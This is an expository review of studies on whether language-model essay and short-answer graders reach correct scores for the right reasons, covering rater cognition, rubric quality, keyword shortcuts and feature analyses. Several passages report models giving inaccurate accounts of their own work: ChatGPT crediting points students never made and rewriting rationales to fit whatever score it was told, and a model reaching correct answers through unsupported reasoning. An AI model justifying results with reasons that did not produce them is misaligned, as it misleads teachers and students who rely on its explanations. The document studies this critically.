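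Unlike Hua and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had several people's comments on the same texts, and those comments differed a great deal. When Assessor B commented on a text, B named 3.8 problems on average, compared with 1.3 for C and F. A model that matched C's comments perfectly would therefore not have matched B's. The three assessors' scores also agreed poorly, with QWKs between 0.25 and 0.41 for the three pairs.

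### Praise and criticism in teachers' comments

A newer comparison suggests that models find more faults than people and also leave out most of the praise. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compares teachers' comments on 1,966 paragraphs from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction with six models' comments on the same paragraphs. It sorts every comment into one of seven types, such as praise, mistakes, requests for more detail ("elaboration") and reminders of what the assignment requires ("task constraints").

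In one paragraph, a student describes the television shows and music that she and a relative are obsessed with. The teacher praised the details, then asked what central idea they served and who the audience was. Gemini 2 Flash's feedback was that too many sentences began with "I love". Feedback from Mistral 7B, a small open model, was to add more specific details and personal examples, although the paragraph is already full of them. A measure based on topic would treat the teacher's and Mistral's comments as similar, since both are about details.

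In the composition course, 27 percent of the teacher's comments on first drafts and 85 percent on final drafts were mainly praise. For the models, the share was never above 0.2 percent. Explaining the seven comment types to the models, or adding examples of each, didn't fix this. Gemini still wrote no comments that were mainly praise, and for most models the overall mix of comment types moved further from the human mix.

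The teacher's mix of comments also depended on how good the student was. Praise made up 42 percent of the comments to students in the upper half of the class and 27 percent of those to the lower half, while reminders about the assignment made up 18 percent for the upper half and 30 percent for the lower. Gemini's mix barely varied with the student's level. It asked for elaboration in 57 percent of its comments to the stronger students and 54 percent of those to the weaker ones.

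This is limited evidence about grading, because the teachers were helping students revise, and a teacher may praise a draft to encourage its writer, whatever grade it deserves. There was also only one composition teacher. Each comment got only one label, so when a model compliments a draft and then points out a fault, the comment may not count as praise. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned most of the labels, after agreeing well with human coders on a sample (a kappa of 0.78). The models studied, like those in the other two studies, are well behind current ones.

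Still, the pattern fits what Wang and colleagues found with different students, prompts and models. The pattern matters for rationales because essays get high scores mostly for their strengths. A rationale that lists only three faults for an essay scored 9 out of 10 doesn't explain the score, even if it is accurate about all three.

### What raters say while they score

All these comparisons treat the human comments as the standard. Whether that is justified depends partly on how people arrive at a score, which researchers have studied by asking raters to think aloud. Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001), in *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, recorded ten experienced teachers of English as they scored 60 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study in English. The teachers had no set criteria, so they had to decide for themselves what each score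 meant.

The raters' talk contained 37 kinds of decision, from classifying errors to imagining the writer's situation. Typically, a rater first looked over the essay's length, paragraphs and handwriting or type. Then the rater read it, reacting to the language and ideas, and finally settled on a score while summing up and reinterpreting those reactions. Some raters, though, dealt with the ideas before the errors, while others went back and forth between them. With weak essays, raters often talked mainly about the errors.

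The recordings include influences that would seldom appear in a written rationale. One rater pulled out the shortest essays before reading them because they were good candidates for a score of 1. Another remarked that typed essays were easier to deal with. The same rater went through an essay's structure, examples and grammar, wavered between a 4 and a 5, and gave it a 5, though almost everything the rater had said would have justified a 4 equally well.

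A detailed rubric doesn't remove this looseness. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied four experienced raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They scored each text on four criteria, with a written description for every level. They tried to stay close to those descriptions, but their first impression of a text also strongly influenced them. When the two conflicted, they resolved the conflict by what Lumley calls a "somewhat indeterminate process". Their scores still agreed fairly well, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.71 to 0.91. Lumley had picked texts that had previously received surprising scores, so such conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary marking.

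Two people, like a person and a model, can thus agree on a score for different reasons. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, which summarizes a series of studies, reports that raters who agree closely with others consider different aspects of an essay from raters who agree less. If so, a model's reasons could resemble those of one group of competent raters but not those of another.

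A written reason can also be too vague to determine a score. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Assessor F wrote "Decent number of citations" three times, with scores of 6, 7 and 8. A model could copy the comment word for word and still be unable to predict the score from it.

Think-aloud recordings also have limits. They capture only what raters can put into words, and having to talk may make raters read more carefully than usual. But raters speak before and during the decision as well as after it, so they have less chance to revise their reasons than when they write a comment after scoring.

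### The halo effect

The first impressions that Lumley describes can produce a halo effect, in which a rater's overall liking for an essay influences their judgment of each criterion. It can also influence their comments. If elegant sentences lead a teacher to praise ordinary ideas, a model that calls the ideas ordinary will be correct even though it disagrees with the teacher.

A halo is hard to distinguish from the ordinary correlation between good qualities. One sign of a halo is that scores for different criteria correlate more strongly when they come from the same rater than when they come from different raters. Suppose each criterion score is the sum of the essay's real quality on that criterion and the rater's general liking for the essay. Both parts have a variance of 1, and the real qualities of ideas and grammar correlate at 0.5. If the raters' likings are unrelated to each other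 and to quality, one rater's scores for ideas and grammar correlate at (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 because of the halo, while one rater's scores for ideas and another rater's scores for grammar correlate at only 0.5/2 = 0.25.

If the same elegant sentences sway every rater, however, both correlations are 0.75. They would also both be 0.75 if there were no halo and essays with better ideas simply had better grammar to that degree. Human scores alone therefore can't reveal a halo that raters share. This would also be the easiest kind of halo for a model to learn from human grading, and comparing the model with more people wouldn't reveal it.

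Models agreed with the assessors slightly better when each criterion had a separate prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the assessors also judged each criterion on its own. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had scored most criteria lower than the assessors did, and separate prompts raised its average on seven of the nine. That alone would improve agreement, whether or not the assessors had judged the criteria separately.

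### Do tutors choose their evidence afterwards?

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, argue that human graders may quote passages mainly to justify scores they reached in other ways. They describe 400 grading records in which ten tutors scored 100 stories by secondary-school students on ten criteria, marked passages in each story and linked them to the criteria. Talsania and colleagues report that deleting a criterion from a record greatly changes the score they reconstruct from it, while deleting the quoted passages hardly changes it.

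The result follows from their formula, whatever the tutors were doing. For each criterion in each story, they calculate how far the quotations support the mark:

$$p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\text{marks given}}{\text{maximum marks}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages that the tutor quoted for that criterion. The sum runs over the passages, but the fraction inside it is the same for all of them. One tutor quoted four passages about a story's characters and gave a third of the available marks, so the average is 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if any one of the quotations were removed, whether that was the most telling sentence in the story or a random one.

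Deleting quotations changes the result only if all four are removed, because Talsania and colleagues set $p$ to 0 when a criterion has no quotations. The support for that mark then falls to zero. So the formula can make quotations look useless when some are deleted and indispensable when all are. The paper gives no figures for either case.

The importance of the criteria is also built into the reconstructed score. The score is a weighted sum of the $p$ values, so deleting a criterion removes its term, and the weights are larger for criteria on which $p$ varies more from story to story. Talsania and colleagues first found which criteria lowered the score most when deleted. They then tested whether deleting three of these lowered it more than deleting three that had mattered least, which was almost certain because they had chosen the criteria by the same measure. Deleting the first three lowered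 the score by about 25 percent, and deleting the other three lowered it by less than 1 percent.

The tutors' actual scores stayed fixed throughout, and Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show what caused those scores. To find out, someone would have to remove or rewrite a quoted passage and ask tutors to score the story again. The formula provides no evidence for the claim about quotations, though the claim may well be right, since raters do form impressions early and then look for ways to express them.

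Other findings in the paper don't depend on the formula. The number of passages that a tutor quoted for each criterion explained only 16 percent of the variation in total scores. Counting quotations is therefore a poor way to infer what a grader valued, which isn't surprising, because a tutor may quote a passage to praise it or to criticize it. The tutors also differed in severity. One analysis attributed 6.8 percent of all variation in scores to who did the grading and most of the rest to differences between the stories. The tutor accounted for about 31 percent of the variation that the stories didn't explain. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the analysis covered 183 records on 50 stories.

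The tutors also differed in what they quoted. Talsania and colleagues sorted them into two groups by the criteria they attached quotations to, and the grouping stayed fairly stable when they repeated the analysis on resampled stories. One group concentrated on accuracy, style and register, and averaged 1.68 quotations per story about accuracy. The other spread its quotations more evenly over description, theme and similar qualities, and averaged 0.68 about accuracy. A model that mostly quotes grammatical errors would resemble the first group much more closely than the second.

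## Can a model reach the correct score with a wrong justification?

A model's rationale can differ from a human grader's without being wrong, because two graders can quote different passages and both be right. Someone has to check the rationale against the student's text and the rubric to tell whether it is wrong. This is easiest with short science answers, because their rubrics list the points that earn marks.

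### Three kinds of wrong justification

*Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2023) uses a question about an experiment in which students put samples of four materials in vinegar. The written procedure leaves out several details, and the question asks what else someone would need to know to repeat the experiment. Naming three relevant details earns the full 3 points. Suppose a student answers, "You need to know how much vinegar to use and what kind of containers," and a model gives the correct score of 2.

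The model's rationale might read, "The answer names the amount of vinegar and the temperature of the room," when the student never mentioned temperature but did give another detail that the model missed. The invented detail and the missed one cancel in the count, much as errors on separate criteria can cancel in a total.

A rationale can also be true but cite something the rubric gives no points for, such as "The answer is a clear, complete sentence." If the model really gave the 2 points for that, the rationale would be a faithful account of a bad reason, and a teacher could learn more from it than from a better-sounding but unfaithful one.

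A rationale may also name the right criterion without supporting the particular score. For example, "The answer identifies information missing from the procedure" may be true of the answer being graded, but it would also be true of an answer worth 1 or 3. A quick test is to cover the score and try to work it out from the rationale.

The March 2023 version of ChatGPT made mistakes like these when Li, Gui and colleagues gave it the rubric but no scored examples. It credited an answer about cell membranes with key points that the student hadn't made. It wrote that an answer about protein synthesis showed some understanding but missed several key elements, a description that would fit more than one score. In one rationale, it first awarded 1 point but ended by recommending 0. Adding scored examples to the prompt made such mistakes less common. The paper doesn't report how many of the faulty rationales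 came with a correct score.

### Correct scores by luck

If there are three possible scores, a grader that picks one at random is right a third of the time, whatever the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose a grader has a valid reason for a share $v$ of its scores, is always right about those, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = v + \frac{1-v}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{3a-1}{2}.$$

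A grader that is right 60 percent of the time has a valid reason for only 40 percent of the answers. It scores another 20 percent correctly by luck, so a third of its correct scores are lucky. At 90 percent accuracy, only about one correct score in 18 is lucky.

QWK corrects for lucky guesses, since a grader that guessed every score would get a QWK of about 0. But a model without a valid reason will probably rely on something that usually goes with good answers, such as technical vocabulary, rather than guess at random. If that shortcut is right 70 percent of the time, a grader that has valid reasons for only a third of the answers and uses the shortcut for the rest would reach 80 percent accuracy, and more than half of its correct scores would come from the shortcut. QWK doesn't correct for this, because the shortcut agrees with human raters more often than chance would.

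### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap between scores and reasons in an early controlled study, *Unveiling Scoring Processes*. They asked Mixtral, an open model, to write an analytic rubric for each of 12 middle-school science questions, mostly about physics. Each rubric was a short list of rules describing what a good answer must do. People had already written rubrics for these questions, with an average of 2.25 rules each.

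The researchers then compared the two sets of rules. A program rated how similar each pair of rules was in meaning, from 0 to 1, and any pair that reached 0.6 counted as a match. Precision is the share of the model's rules that match a human rule, and recall is the share of the human rules that match one of the model's. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

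If people write two rules and the model writes three, with only one rule in both lists, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

In a second step, Mixtral scored 100 student answers to each question and had to follow a given rubric strictly. The rubric was either the human one or one that Mixtral had written earlier. In a control condition, it had no analytic rubric at all. The table shows averages over the 12 questions:

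| Rubric used for scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scores matching the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 34.8% |
| Written by people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| Written by Mixtral after seeing one other question's rubric | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Written by Mixtral after seeing the other 11 questions' rubrics | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus the question's holistic rubric | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 54.6% |
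| The same 11 rubrics, plus graded student answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 48.4% |

The important comparison is between the fourth row and the last, where Mixtral saw up to five student answers with their human scores before writing the rubric. F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and two-thirds of Mixtral's rules now had no human counterpart. Accuracy fell only from 49.4 to 48.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,200 answers behind each figure. Someone who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that the rules had become much worse.

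The study is weaker evidence about models that grade well, because Mixtral graded poorly. Some questions had two score levels and the others had three. The researchers chose equal numbers of answers at each level, so guessing would have been right at least a third of the time. Without a rubric, Mixtral did no better than guessing. Even with the human rubric, which gave it the right reasons, it got about half the scores wrong.

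The study also compares general rules, not the reasons for individual scores, and Mixtral may not have followed the rules it was given. The rubrics had some effect, since even the worst set raised accuracy by more than 13 points compared with using no rubric. But perhaps any list of requirements would have helped Mixtral tell a weak answer from a strong one, even if most of the requirements were wrong.

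### Keyword shortcuts

Wu and colleagues examined the rules that had no match. After seeing graded answers, Mixtral mostly went wrong by listing keywords instead of describing the reasoning an answer should contain. One question asks students to explain how their model (their scientific account of what happens) shows that heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. Mixtral wrote good rules for this question when it was given only example rubrics. When it was also given graded answers, it wrote "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating" and an otherwise identical rule about the molecules' kinetic energy.

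Neither rule requires the student to connect heat with movement. Consider three invented answers:

- "Heating gives the water molecules more kinetic energy, so they move faster and the temperature goes up."
- "My model shows the water molecules and their kinetic energy before and after heating."
- "On the stove the tiny bits of water speed up, and that's why it gets hotter."

A grader that looks for the keywords would accept the first two answers and reject the third. A teacher would accept the first and third, perhaps with a note about the third's vocabulary.

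The shortcut can still give mostly correct scores. Suppose 50 of 100 students understand the idea and 45 of them use both terms, while only 10 of the other 50 do. The keyword grader correctly accepts 45 answers and correctly rejects 40, so it is right about 85 students, but it ignores the explanation in every case. Wu and colleagues point out that students who learned what the grader was looking for could write the keywords without any reasoning. They didn't test Mixtral on such answers, so the study shows that the model wrote keyword rules but not how often those rules led it to give an undeserved score.

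Mixtral may have picked up keywords because it saw only a few scored answers. A model can easily find words that appear only in the good answers, but it has to infer the reasons for the scores. More graded answers would rule out some accidental keywords, but not those that nearly every good answer contains.

Li, Gui and colleagues found a related problem in a grader that matched human scores much more closely. They trained Longformer, an older and smaller language model, on more than a thousand scored answers to each of four science and biology questions. They gave it the students' answers but not the questions, the accepted points or the rubrics, and it still matched the human score 77 percent of the time, with a QWK of 0.82. ChatGPT, which was given the question, the accepted points, the rubric and a few scored examples, matched the human score 60 percent of the time, with a QWK of 0.64.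 When the researchers also gave Longformer the question, the accepted points and the rubric, its accuracy fell slightly to 76 percent.

They take this as a sign that such graders may rely on accidental features instead of checking answers against the accepted points. That may be right, but a program could also learn what the accepted points look like from a thousand scored answers to the same question, and the scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

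### Do better rubrics produce better scores?

Wu and colleagues also have a result that points the other way. Across the six rows of the table, the closer a rubric was to the human one, the more accurate the scores tended to be. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the rows on F1 with their order on accuracy:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a row's two ranks and $n$ is the number of rows. Only two rows change rank. The human rubric ranks first on F1 and second on accuracy, and the rubric that Mixtral wrote using the holistic rubric ranks second on F1 and first on accuracy. So $\sum d^2$ is 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$.

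That is a high correlation, but it comes from only six settings and doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Four of the six accuracies lie within two percentage points of each other. The no-rubric setting was also almost certain to come last on both measures, so it is weak evidence about whether one rubric is better than another. Among the other five settings, the two rankings would agree this well by chance about 4 percent of the time. Better rules are therefore probably linked to better scores, but over most of the range the gain was tiny, with accuracy rising by one point while F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.66.

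In the two most accurate settings, Mixtral scored about four points better with its own best rubric than with the human one. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows its own style of writing more easily. If so, how well a rubric works for a model depends partly on its wording, not only on whether its rules are right.

F1 is also flawed, because the matching program could reject a scientifically correct rule. For a question about a ball, people had written that the air particles inside move faster when the ball warms up. After seeing a single example rubric, Mixtral wrote that the air molecules move slower and take up less space when the temperature is lower, so the ball looks less inflated. This describes the same physics in reverse, but the program counted it as wrong. That is defensible, because the question was about heating, and a student who can explain cooling may not be able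 to explain heating. But it is a much smaller fault than requiring only keywords, and F1 counts the two equally.

This weakens some comparisons between rows more than others. When Wu and colleagues sorted the unmatched rules by hand, they found that wording problems like the reversed rule were common in the rubrics written after one example, while the usual fault in those written after graded answers was a lack of any reasoning. The fall to 0.35 therefore seems to reflect mostly real mistakes, although the researchers sorted the rules themselves and covered only nine of the 12 questions.

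### Checking rationales one at a time

Someone has to read the rationales to tell whether the reason for a particular score was right, because comparing rubrics can't show this. Li, Gui and colleagues had two doctoral students in computer science read the rationales for 219 answers to their four questions. The doctoral students checked whether each rationale correctly identified the accepted points in the answer and applied the rubric in a way that fitted those points and the score.

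In its rationales, ChatGPT applied the rubric properly in 86 percent of cases but identified the right points in only 52 percent. So when a rationale was wrong, ChatGPT had usually misread the student's answer and then applied the rubric sensibly to that misreading. A teacher who checked only whether the rationale agreed with the score would have missed the error.

The researchers also ran an automatic version of the cover-the-score test. They trained a program to predict ChatGPT's score from its rationale alone, and it was right 87 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the question. They conclude that the rationales could be considered somewhat faithful. But ChatGPT usually states in its rationale how many things the answer earned credit for ("This response describes two additional pieces of information"), which nearly reveals the score. A rationale can therefore pass the test even if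 both pieces of information are invented.

The paper doesn't report how many of ChatGPT's correct scores had faulty rationales, but its figures give a range. Out of 100 answers, ChatGPT would score about 60 correctly and identify the right points in 52. If all 52 were among the correctly scored answers, the other 8 correct scores, or about 13 percent, would have faulty rationales. If all 48 answers with faulty rationales were scored correctly, the share would be 80 percent.

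The true share is probably closer to the low end for questions like these, because each point that a model misses or invents changes the count and usually the score. A model can get the right score from the wrong points only if its errors cancel. An essay rubric that asks for "adequately elaborated" reasons has no such count, so a false remark in a rationale can leave the score unchanged.

Even the lower limit is uncertain, because the two doctoral students judged the rationales differently. One accepted the points in 60 percent of ChatGPT's rationales and the other in only 38 percent. The lower limit is zero using the first student's rate and 37 percent using the second's. The students mostly read different answers, but their agreement on this question was only moderate for the answers they both read (kappa 0.46). Neither had a background in exam assessment.

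A score counts as "correct" if it matches the recorded human score, which is sometimes wrong. One answer to the vinegar question breaks off after "In order to replicate this procedures, you would need to". Its recorded score is 3 out of 3, perhaps because part of the text was lost. ChatGPT gave it 0 and explained that the answer was incomplete. To justify a 3, it would have had to invent three details. The comparison still counts the 0 as wrong, though ChatGPT's justification was sound.

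### Reasons written to fit a score

Li, Gui and colleagues needed good rationales to train a smaller grader, but nobody had written any for these answers. Like earlier work, they assumed that a rationale supports its score whenever the score is correct. When ChatGPT's score was wrong, they told it the human score and asked for a rationale that matched it.

ChatGPT justified the scores that researchers gave it by changing which parts of a student's answer it credited. One student, asked to describe ways that substances move across a cell membrane, wrote that in active transport an enzyme opens the cell and extra energy helps the object in. ChatGPT first gave the whole answer 2 points, with no credit for active transport on the grounds that enzymes don't open the membrane. When the researchers told it that the score was 3, it credited active transport and left out the objection. On a question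 about protein synthesis, it first credited a student with two steps, but credited only one when told that the score was 1.

The researchers present these as improved rationales, and they probably were better as training material. The smaller grader matched human scores 70 percent of the time, but only 55 percent when the researchers left this step out. Its rationales were also more accurate than ChatGPT's, with the right points in 83 percent of cases. Even if all the other 17 percent accompanied correct scores, at most 17 of every 70 correct scores, or 24 percent, could have had the wrong points. Knowing the correct score may have helped ChatGPT notice points it had missed.

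But the examples also show that a convincing rationale proves little, since ChatGPT justified two different scores for the same student answer. The rationale can't have produced the score in this procedure, because the score came from a person. Li, Gui and colleagues warn that if the human score is wrong, ChatGPT has to write a rationale that may not make sense. The small grader learned from such rationales, and it also gives the score before the reasons.

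### What newer audits measure

Li, Bobrov and colleagues (2024) note in *AERA Chat* that few rationales for graded answers are publicly available and that annotation by hand is expensive, so developers typically rely on noisy rationales written by language models. The paper presents a platform for evaluating rationales and comparing the methods that generate them.

ChatGPT's 52 percent comes from a March 2023 model, well behind those teachers can use at the end of 2026, so it is not a good estimate for newer models. Better models probably misread short answers less often. The share of correct scores with faulty rationales is harder to predict, because faulty rationales and wrong scores both become rarer as a grader improves. An audit would have to report how often each occurs.

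Outside essay scoring, researchers have checked whether a model's reasoning supports its correct answers. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model trained on logic problems with rewards for correct final answers but not for correct steps. The model made four attempts at each of 500 new problems and got 1,768 of the 2,000 answers right. The researchers then checked the reasoning behind only those correct answers. In 10.6 percent of them, the steps the model had already established weren't enough to prove the answer. The model wrote about 50 steps per correct answer, and about 5 percent of the steps didn't follow from the problem, which comes to nearly three faulty steps per answer.

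A second model, trained on complete correct proofs, had gaps in only 2.3 percent of its correct answers. Rewarding only the answers therefore left more of them unsupported than teaching the steps did, though most of the reasoning was sound in both cases. A model grader trained only on human scores is in a similar position to the first model, because its training does not directly penalize a wrong justification for a correct score.

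*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that when models answered clinical questions, their explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones. An explanation scored poorly on faithfulness if the facts it cited made little difference to the answer. One possible reason for the pattern is that many easy cases contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing the one the model cites changes nothing. Erasure tests have the same weakness on essays that repeat a point. A low faithfulness score for a correct answer can therefore mean that other evidence also supported the answer, not that the stated reason was false.

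The logic audit avoids this problem because it checks whether the steps prove the answer, which has a definite yes or no. Essay rationales can rarely be checked this way, because whether an essay "supports its position with adequate detail" is a matter of judgment. The two doctoral students often disagreed even on the much simpler question of which scientific facts a student had mentioned.

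## Which features of an essay go with a model's score, and which with a human's?

Researchers can also look for a grader's reasons without reading its rationales. They measure features of many essays, such as length, spelling errors and range of vocabulary, and calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the model's scores and with the human graders' scores. If the model's scores rise with range of vocabulary and the human graders' scores don't, the model and the humans probably grade for different reasons.

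The simplest calculation is a correlation between one feature and one grader's scores. A regression takes several features at once and estimates, for each one, how much the score differs between essays that differ in that feature but are alike in the others. Researchers never measure everything else that affects the score, so this estimate doesn't equal the weight the grader gives the feature.

### Why correlated features make the weights uncertain

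The invented content grader from earlier gives content a weight of 0.8 and language 0.2, and the language grader does the reverse. Content and language are correlated at 0.7. Software can count spelling errors but can't easily measure how good an argument is, so a researcher might measure only language. For the content grader, the regression would then give language a coefficient of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, which includes part of the effect of content because essays with better language usually have better content too. For the language grader, the coefficient would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. The two graders would look similar, even though the language grader gives language four times the weight that the content grader does.

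If the researcher measures content as well, the regression gets both weights right on average, but less precisely. It has to learn from the essays in which content and language differ, and those are scarce. When two features correlate at $r$, the uncertainty in each weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 between two features multiplies the standard error of their estimated weights by 1.4, and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by 3.2. At 0.95, the researcher would need about ten times as many essays to estimate the weights as precisely as for uncorrelated features.

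One remedy is principal component analysis, which combines correlated features into a few uncorrelated components. The estimates become steadier, but if scores rise with a component that combines length and number of facts, the analysis can't show which of the two matters.

### Six models on school and learner essays

Mathew and colleagues compared six models with human raters on 1,783 of the newspaper letters and 1,569 of the patience stories from ASAP. They also used 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, from a collection called DREsS. Each of those essays has scores from 1 to 5 for content, organization and language. The table gives the QWK between each grader and a human rater, with the ordinary correlation in brackets:

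| | Newspaper letter | Patience story | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 (0.72) | 0.72 (0.72) | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 (0.54) | 0.17 (0.40) | 0.12 (0.45) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.19 (0.49) | 0.19 (0.32) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 (0.47) | 0.14 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.46) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.22) | 0.20 (0.34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 (0.42) | 0.15 (0.39) | 0.32 (0.41) |
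| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 (0.34) | 0.16 (0.31) | 0.19 (0.36) |

On ASAP, no model agreed with human raters nearly as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and newer models were not consistently better than older ones. But the models' correlations with human scores were much higher than their QWKs. By Uto's approximation, Llama 3's QWK on the letters would have been about 0.57 if its scores had the same average and spread as the human scores. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the models used the scale rather than how they ranked the essays.

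The set-up may have mattered too. Kucia and colleagues got a QWK of 0.60 from a closely related Llama model on other school essays. But in Mathew and colleagues' tests, telling the models the students' grade level or showing them two scored essays brought only small, inconsistent gains.

Mathew and colleagues grouped the essays by human score to see where the models and people disagreed. The models generally scored weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. The researchers then read the essays with the largest disagreements. The weak ones were often readable but short and undeveloped, and the models gave them some credit for answering the question. The strong ones often had small errors, which the models pointed out in their feedback. LanguageTool, an automatic checker, found at least one error in every essay with the top human score, and most of the errors were in spelling.

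Mathew and colleagues conclude that models overrate short, undeveloped essays and mark developed ones down for small errors. This fits Kucia and colleagues' finding that their model scored grammar about a point lower than people did. But grouping essays by human score would produce some of this pattern between any two graders who agree imperfectly. With a correlation of 0.72 and equal spreads, essays that one human rater places 2 points above average will be only about 1.4 points above average for another, so the second rater, like the models, would seem to mark strong essays down and weak ones up.

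Essays at the extremes of the scale are also poor evidence of the cause. A letter that people gave 6 out of 6 can only get the same score or a lower one from a model. If the model gives it a 4, the rationale has to mention faults, whatever led to the score, and spelling errors are easy to mention. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that existing data can't test whether people tolerate small errors more than models do. A test would need equally well-developed essays with and without errors. LanguageTool may also have counted some false errors, since the ASAP essays contain placeholders such as @PERSON1 in place of names.

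### Praise, criticism and the score

Mathew and colleagues also related each model's scores to its feedback. After reading 50 samples of feedback for each collection, they listed words for each criterion, such as variants of "organization" and "grammar". A small language model then labelled each mention as praise or criticism, and the researchers dropped neutral and uncertain cases.

The models gave more praise and less criticism as scores rose. On the DREsS essays, criticism was common at low scores and rare at the top, and the models often praised more than 80 percent of high-scoring essays on a given criterion. On the newspaper letters, the trend was clear for content, organization and awareness of audience but irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. The rubric for the letters doesn't list the last three as separate criteria, which may be why the models wrote about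 them less consistently.

To estimate which criteria mattered most, the researchers trained a proxy model, a simpler program that predicts a grader's scores. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For the patience story, the proxy predicted each model's total score from eight counts: mentions of praise and mentions of criticism for each of four criteria (ideas, organization, style and conventions).

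They then divided each prediction among the counts by a method called SHAP. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. The share of count $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the full set of counts and $v(S)$ is the prediction from only the counts in $S$. In words, SHAP adds the counts one at a time, notes how much the prediction moves when count $i$ joins, and averages over every possible order.

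Suppose the average predicted score is 6. The prediction rises to 8 if we know only that the feedback praises the ideas, falls to 5 if we know only that it criticizes the conventions, and is 6.5 if we know both. If the praise is counted first, it adds 2 points and the criticism then takes away 1.5. If the criticism is counted first, it takes away 1 point and the praise then adds 1.5. Averaged over the two orders, the praise contributes +1.75 and the criticism −1.25, which add up to the half-point difference between 6 and 6.5.

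The next table shows the average size of these shares for the GPT models, ignoring plus and minus signs. In each cell, the number for praise comes before the number for criticism:

| | Ideas | Organization | Style | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.27 | 0.02 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.15 |

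Praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's scores. The best predictor of GPT-3.5's scores was criticism of conventions, but only narrowly, and when praise and criticism are combined, style and organization predict its scores slightly better than conventions do. GPT-5 mini's scores depended on a more even mix.

These numbers describe XGBoost's predictions, so they describe the grader only as far as XGBoost imitates it well, as Mathew and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious limit is that the counts come from the feedback rather than the essay. The model was prompted to give its score before its explanation. If a model picked scores at random and then wrote comments to suit them, praise would still rise with the score, and SHAP would still rank some criteria as most important. The match therefore shows that the feedback is consistent with the scores, but it doesn't show that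 the stated reasons produced them.

The shares also depend on how much a count varies from story to story. If a model praised the ideas in every story equally often, praise for ideas would get a share of zero, however much the ideas affected the score. GPT-3.5 gave mostly low scores, which may be why criticism has such a large share in its row. The collections contain no human comments to analyze the same way, so the table shows that the models differ from each other but not how they differ from people.

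### When overall scores agree

In Mathew and colleagues' study, the models and people disagreed about both the scores and the features. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented in April 2026, reports different preferences despite highly consistent overall scores. It compares the model Qwen with human raters on 505 English essays by high-school students in China, using 16 features of the texts. Qwen's scores depended more on language (accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences), especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters gave more weight to content and visual presentation and tolerated minor errors. For Qwen, complex vocabulary could make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling.

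This result fits the example of the invented graders with opposite weights. It is more direct evidence than Mathew and colleagues' because the scores themselves agreed. But part of the difference may come from what each grader saw. If people read handwritten pages and Qwen read typed copies, Qwen could not have given presentation any weight. Neat handwriting is also not part of what an English test is meant to measure, so on that point the human raters would be the ones grading for the wrong reason.

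Scores from models and humans can correlate with the same features to nearly the same degree. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) relates 48 essay features to reference levels of proficiency in French. The number of errors had the strongest correlation with these levels (−0.79), followed by measures of varied vocabulary (0.64). When the researchers replaced the reference levels with those from a single human rater or a single scoring program, the correlations changed by only about 0.01 on average. The programs' levels correlated slightly more strongly with the features than the human raters' did.

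Those programs had learned from essays with human-assigned levels, while Qwen and the models in Mathew and colleagues' study are general-purpose language models. Fitting a program to human scores can evidently bring its pattern of correlations very close to the human one. Agreement is also easy to reach on a language certificate, because its writers range from beginners to advanced learners. Fewer errors, better vocabulary and longer sentences go together across that range, so graders who weight these features differently will show similar correlations.

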